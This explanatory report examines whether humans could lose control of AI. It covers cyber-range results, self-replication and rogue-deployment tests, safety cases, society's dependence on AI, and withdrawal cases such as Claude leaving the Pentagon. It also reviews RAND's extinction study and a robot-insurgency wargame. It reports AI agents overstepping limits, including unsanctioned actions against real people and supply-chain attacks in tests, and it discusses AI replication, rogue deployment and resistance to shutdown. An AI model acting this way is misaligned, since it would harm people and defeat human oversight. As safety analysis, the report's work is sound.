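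By December, models had beaten a much harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. Nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the company's research systems in every completed run, without human help. The table adds times and costs from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and the number of runs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

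| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | Never succeeded | – | – |

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security staff or defending AI responded to the attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' own protections, which did not work well in the simulation. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

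The improvement extended beyond one network. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than half.

A model that succeeds in a simulation has shown an ability, at least under those conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence, because a newer or better-equipped model may succeed a few months later, as happened with Zero Energy. Neither result shows who would win a real contest for control. In Zero Energy, nobody disconnected a server, changed the passwords or restored the system from a backup, and the models only had to reach their objective once. An AI resisting shutdown would have to hold on to what it had taken, against people who could cut the power and use AI systems of their own.

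The lack of defenders probably matters less for the break-in. Mandiant, a company that investigates cyberattacks, found that in 2024 intruders typically spent 11 days inside a network before anyone noticed, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than one day. Active defenders would matter much more afterwards, once people knew they had an intruder and tried to remove it.

### Finding resources and keeping copies running

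An AI that people were trying to shut down would be harder to stop if it had copies on computers they did not control. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the skills this would take, such as obtaining money and computing power and keeping a copy running for a long time. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when given ten attempts at each. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. Those models are now far behind the leading ones.

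METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside the companies that build them, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR, an evaluation group, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. The newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* explains that the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation.

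METR based this judgement on tests and company information, and did not see a rogue deployment survive or fail. The companies could withdraw without public notice and remove details they did not want published. METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion. The assessment ended in March 2026, before the release of the models that solved Zero Energy, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

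Whether copies of an AI could survive depends on how fast they spread and how fast people remove them. If people have a 10% chance each month of finding and removing any given copy, that copy has a 28% chance of lasting a year. But if each copy sets up more than one new copy every ten months on average, their number still grows, much as an epidemic does. Unlike a virus, the most capable models need a lot of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in large data centres with known owners. This gives people an advantage, but it would shrink if capable models came to need less computing power, or if the owners did not want to switch their data centres off.

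### Whether models would try

Some models have overstepped their limits in tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) covers a different set of AISI tests, in which the model took harmful actions in 29.2% of cases without touching any real system. Overstepping a limit during a task falls far short of trying to hold out against humanity, but these results make it hard to argue that current models are safe simply because they would never do anything of the kind.

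A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe, or because safeguards would stop it if it tried. A structured argument of this sort is called a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all of these arguments. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that it has failed to notice severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, however, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's overall rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

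METR's review of that part of the report came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

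A safety case that relies on a model's limited capability gets weaker as models improve, even if nothing else changes. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is then 1 in 2,000. If the model becomes more capable and the 1% rises to 50%, the overall risk becomes 1 in 40, which is fifty times as high. To bring the risk back down, the developer would have to cut the chance of misalignment or of safeguard failure by a factor of about fifty.

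Developers also need to know how capable their models are, which is becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

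A long record of good behaviour cannot fully replace the argument from limited capability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6 but weaker evidence about a much more capable successor, which might make the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes. Among the limitations of its safety case, Anthropic lists that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

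### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that controlled every computer in the world would still need people unless it could run the power stations and replace broken parts itself. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the test of self-sufficiency as whether AI systems could keep increasing their numbers if a plague killed every human. They would have to repair their surroundings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips.

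In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said she thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, put the chance of this happening within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world much more slowly than people expect. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, though he doubts that they needed any major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long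 the remaining 1% would take. Even after engineers build a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, Lee expects that making 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones will take another ten to twenty years.

The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Cotra also puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Both sides agree that the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the software that controls them, which could improve as quickly as other AI has. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile with the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot to match it. Others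 reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the weaknesses of cameras.

This disagreement may matter less than it seems, because Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Durability is harder to work around. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

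The number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts as well as how many are made. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and 160 million after fourteen. But if each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, even a yearly output of 10 million would keep fewer than 200,000 working at any one time. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. For her ten-year forecast to hold, it seems that either robot output must more than double each year or the production system must run with far fewer workers.

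She also thinks superintelligent AI could design tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and so not need most of the robots. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Current tests provide little evidence about this route, which could make forecasts based on robot production badly wrong.

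Unwritten knowledge could also be an obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make an existing factory much more productive. But demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, so companies that want to build new factories have a strong reason to make this expertise easier to copy.

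Lee also expects robots and people to keep working together. A specialised machine bolted to the floor can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, if someone brings it parts and repairs it. People would then do a small share of the work, but in places all over the world. If robots can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile that supplies a mineral AI needs, someone still has to be there to do the rest. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee concludes that AI would need far more than a few thousand people, perhaps tens of millions.

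Lee and Cotra both think weaker milestones would come sooner than full self-sufficiency. An AI might direct unskilled workers through earpieces and watch through cameras on their heads, so that it needed their physical labor but not their expertise. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Cotra considers it plausible that thousands of people could eventually support millions of robots. She expects such milestones to matter more for policy, because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might be able to coerce or win over enough of them, while tens of millions would be much harder to control.

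The hard point of no return could therefore come well before self-sufficiency, because an AI that still needed human workers could resist shutdown if enough of them cooperated. Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production, from mines to power stations, and count how many people each step needs. She knows of no such count. Repeating it every year would show how quickly the number of people needed was falling, which neither a cyber range nor a forecast can show.

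## How far critical systems depend on AI, and whether it can be withdrawn

The soft point of no return is the point at which people would no longer be willing to switch AI off. How close they are to it depends on how much they have come to rely on AI, and tests of AI models cannot show that. Better evidence comes from looking at what work AI does in systems already in use, whether anyone else could do that work, and what happened when somebody took an AI away.

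Figures on the adoption of AI do not measure how hard it would be to withdraw. If a hospital's doctors all use AI to write up their notes, they could go back to typing tomorrow. But a hospital that had let AI read its scans for ten years, and no longer employed radiologists, would need a long time to go back, even if AI did a smaller share of its work.

### Who can overrule AI, and what would replace it

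On power grids, AI mostly forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, while people in control rooms give the orders. North American reliability standards require these operators to train regularly to restart the grid after a blackout. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the companies had kept the manual controls and people who knew how to use them.

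In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% were fully autonomous. People could not handle today's volume of trades by hand, so the fallback when automated trading fails is to halt it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. A short halt is a reasonable response to a market crash, but halting a payment system is not a reasonable fallback, because shops need it every day.

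Doctors can normally overrule AI. The American Medical Association found that 66% of American doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors to spot sepsis without its help.

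The American military relied on a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, for classified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, called this a mistake. Claude worked inside Maven, a Palantir system that sorts and analyses intelligence. Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Maven is not a weapon, but it influences what commanders know when they decide. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

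Civilian government agencies use AI widely, but often in limited ways. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses at eleven federal agencies in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023, and White House rules from April 2025 require human oversight of the uses with the greatest impact. Some officials want to use AI much more. One told Vincent they got as much done in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, which did not let them build AI agents or connect AI to an inbox.

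Software developers use AI more than almost anyone. In a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them every day. Developers can usually undo an AI's mistakes because they keep earlier versions of their code, although agents have wiped entire company codebases. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies using AI, in which nearly a quarter used AI agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

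In most of these systems, somebody has the authority to overrule the AI, but that authority is of little use if nobody can do the work well enough to notice its mistakes or take over.

### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

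Nineteen doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. If so, the doctors could presumably recover much faster than if they had lost a skill, but the study ended too soon to show whether their detection rate came back.

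The fall may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The earlier and later patients may therefore have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would have fallen. The largest falls came at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as often happens when an unusually good period ends.

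A newer study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

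| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. After it was withdrawn, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This study tests withdrawal more directly than the Polish one, but it included few doctors, and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The experienced Norwegians did not measurably improve with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

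The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of medical deskilling only in the Polish study. Neither study followed doctors who had worked with AI for ten years, which is the kind of dependence that matters for a soft point of no return.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or turned off. Their handling of the controls was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, choosing the next step and recognising failed instruments. If power grid engineers are similar, a drill in which they only throw switches would not test the skills most likely to have faded.

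Some people may never learn to do the work without AI. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67%. People often relearn a forgotten skill quickly, but a generation that had only worked with AI would have to learn from the beginning, perhaps with nobody left to teach them.

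### What happened when people withdrew AI

Four recent cases show how withdrawal works in practice.

| What people withdrew | Who decided | Time taken | Main cost | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | Immediate | Angry users | No, but a second attempt in 2026 did |
| Driverless Waymo cars from freeways, November 2026 | California, then Waymo in other states | Under a week | Slower journeys | An earlier halt in 2026 was temporary |
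| Claude from the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and the defence secretary | About seven months | Moving classified systems to other models | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers, June 2026 | Anthropic, after a government order | Very short | Customers lost the models | No; a successor to Fable 5 is on general release |

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. When OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users' attachment to the model had only delayed its withdrawal, by about six months. The delay gave people time to get used to newer models, so they had replaced one AI with another.

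California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its self-driving cars from the state's freeways, after the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars could still use ordinary streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026).

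The state could act quickly because Waymo needed its permission to operate, and the public lost little because most Californians can drive. Both conditions could change. A city that had replaced most of its buses and taxis with driverless cars, and whose younger residents had never learned to drive, would find it much harder to order those cars off the road.

Removing Claude from the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether AI can be withdrawn from a critical system. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business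 with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

The US government could not immediately stop using Claude after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that a defence official expected disentangling Claude to be very painful, and that Palantir depended on it for its most sensitive military work. Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude because it was already part of many national security systems (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Within days, the military was reportedly using it in the war with Iran (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). This resembles a soft point of no return on a small scale, since officials wanted to drop the system but kept using it because they were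 in the middle of something important.

The Pentagon did stop using Anthropic's tools, though slightly late. It had moved about 90% of its classified work by 10 September, and Maven had switched months earlier. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026). Both men had an interest in describing the switch as a success.

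In August a federal judge blocked the order to the rest of the government but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). The August ruling shows that a withdrawal can fail for legal reasons even when it is technically possible.

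The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier, OpenAI, which announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, as Scientific American reported. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should use several models. This would protect it from any one company but would not reduce the military's dependence on AI in general, and might increase it by making AI more reliable. If replacing one model with a similar one took seven months, replacing all of them with human analysts would presumably take much longer, because the Pentagon would have to find and train the analysts.

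A supplier can withdraw a model much faster than a large customer can replace it. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the American government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Such central control provides a useful off switch, but it also means that one decision or mistake can take a tool away from everyone who depends on it.

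### Shared faults and faster attacks

The security company CrowdStrike caused the largest recent outage on 19 July 2024, when a single faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

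The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which AI did not cause, crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers. It is relevant here because those computers did so much important work and ran the same program. The fault was obvious because the screens turned blue. But if thousands of companies relied on one AI model and it began to give slightly worse advice, it might be months before anyone noticed.

Jackson expects accidents involving AI to become routine. This expectation is based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour and act very quickly, often inside systems that already fit Perrow's description. Jackson puts the likely cost of a single incident between millions and billions of dollars, well below a national catastrophe.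 Frequent accidents could help people keep control by giving them reasons to maintain manual fallbacks.

Deliberate attacks may have the opposite effect. In July 2025 about fifty experts met in Washington and broadly agreed that AI had so far changed cyberattacks only gradually, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Criminals were making plenty of money with phishing and stolen passwords, so they had little reason to build new tools.

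That judgement is now out of date. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It found that the attacks used familiar methods but were faster, more persistent and cheaper, and it thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of the breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

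Even so, faster attacks make AI harder to give up. The experts in Washington described security staff who already faced more alerts than they could handle, and AI can sort alerts and find weaknesses much faster than people. Parts of the National Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the dispute with Anthropic. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, notes that the United States and its closest intelligence allies were warning at the time that advanced AI could soon speed up both attack and defence. A utility that defended its grid with AI could not safely switch it off while attackers were still using AI, even if it distrusted the system.

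### Whether AI is like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call it a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect its main effects to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about fifty uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

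Deep dependence on a technology can be ordinary even when it is irreversible. No modern country could give up electricity, and people accept this because electricity leaves their choices to them. A factory owner whose business could not survive a week without power still decides what to make, whom to employ and when to close. Dependence on AI threatens control mainly where AI also makes such choices, which is the central concern of people who worry about gradual disempowerment.

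Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep those choices. They think more and more jobs will consist of instructing AI and checking its work. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, strict limits on what an AI can reach, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They also expect companies to want such controls, since badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is Cruise, a driverless car company that fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

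California's order to Waymo fits this account well, but anyone can film a self-driving car's mistake in a construction zone. If a ministry took bad advice from AI on pensions or energy, the harm might take twenty years to appear, and officials might never agree on the cause, so market pressure and regulators would both be slower to correct the mistake.

Critics also doubt that people will keep making the important decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives letting AI make most or all of their big decisions. Executives would still be in control if they could replace the AI and understood its advice well enough to know when to do so. If they accepted every recommendation because earlier ones had worked, they would come much closer to merely approving the AI's decisions.

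Part of the disagreement is about how large AI's effects will be and how capable it will become. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about slow adoption but understate AI's impact, because it might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly surpass people who use it, and they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. On questions from May to August 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus found a statistical tie between its ten best AI forecasters and ten professionals, who had been far ahead in the spring of 2025. The tie is consistent with the prediction, but if AI pulls clearly ahead, people will find it harder to justify overruling its advice.

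In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companions took most observers by surprise. They add that other widely predicted harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not happened. They left military AI out of their original essay because they say it needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap for the question of control, since weapons are among the most critical systems and military rivals have the strongest reasons not to switch off AI unless their opponents do too.

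## Scenario studies and crisis exercises

Nobody has yet had to take a critical system back from an AI that resisted. Claude, for example, did nothing to stop the Pentagon from replacing it. Researchers therefore study such resistance through invented scenarios. They have asked whether an AI in control of critical systems could kill everyone, and whether people who had lost control could regain it. Much of this work comes from RAND, an American research organisation that became known during the Cold War for its studies of nuclear strategy. In a report for the American government, RAND (2024) assessed AI as one of six global hazards. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, wrote or co-wrote three of its later studies of these questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

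### Whether AI could cause extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction and left aside whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify.

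Few events would meet that standard, because people are numerous and live almost everywhere. If 99.99% of them died, more than 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate on a huge scale). According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war. The team could not rule out extinction from pathogens, but could not tell whether it was likely. They considered geoengineering a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would add to it. They thought every route would be immensely difficult and none could lead to extinction by accident.

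They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The last is self-sufficiency, which no AI has yet. Without it, an AI would depend on power stations and data centres that would stop working as society collapsed, before the AI had finished. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

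The study is less reassuring than its main message, that extinction would be very hard to bring about. One workable scenario would be enough to refute the hypothesis, and the team thought they might have found one. Even if all three scenarios had failed, others they did not examine might have worked. They also accepted that an attacker could combine several methods, so that each would need to achieve less, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

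The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on these dangers, replied a month later that the study had used the wrong threshold. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could bring about extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

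If the Observatory is right, most of the four requirements become easier to meet. An AI in secure control would not have to hide, because people who discovered its plans could not stop them. It could make human workers build the machines that would later replace them, so it would not have to be self-sufficient at the start. It might not need extinction as a goal, since people have wiped out many species by taking their habitat. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident is convincing for a sudden attack but much less so for several centuries of neglect.

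However, the reply assumes that the AI has gained control and can keep it, which is the claim that most needs an argument. Rotterdam is also a weaker example than it looks. The raid came after four days of fighting against an army that had already occupied much of the country, and the 0.01% figure excludes the soldiers who died. Germany then governed with the help of Dutch officials and police, and lost the country to outside armies within five years. An AI that ruled the whole world would face no outside armies, but it would first need some equivalent of the German army to gain control.

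RAND's study is therefore good evidence that exterminating humanity suddenly would be very difficult. It offers only weak evidence about what might follow a lasting loss of control, and none about permanent disempowerment, in which everyone might survive. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would be useful in any case, such as fewer nuclear weapons, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

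### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Whether people could regain control depends partly on what governments would do in the first few days. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran with four groups from the spring of 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The exercise is designed for 10 to 16 players, who play the American president's most senior security officials and recommend what the president should do.

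The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

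In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Players therefore also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

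Many players thought the United States lacked the tools and plans it would need. They wanted to shut down only the dangerous machines, but they did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a selective shutdown was possible. Private companies own many of these machines, and foreign manufacturers made some. When asked what to protect first, players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In every run, they wanted a way to counterattack, backups for systems such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis.

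One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise any of this. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would destroy machines the country needed for its recovery.

Many players also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI. This is the exercise's most alarming result but also its weakest, because the organisers had written the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario. The scenario moved to its second turn regardless of what the players decided in the first, and nobody played the AI. Players would presumably have been more hopeful if the scenario had put the agents in only two data centres.

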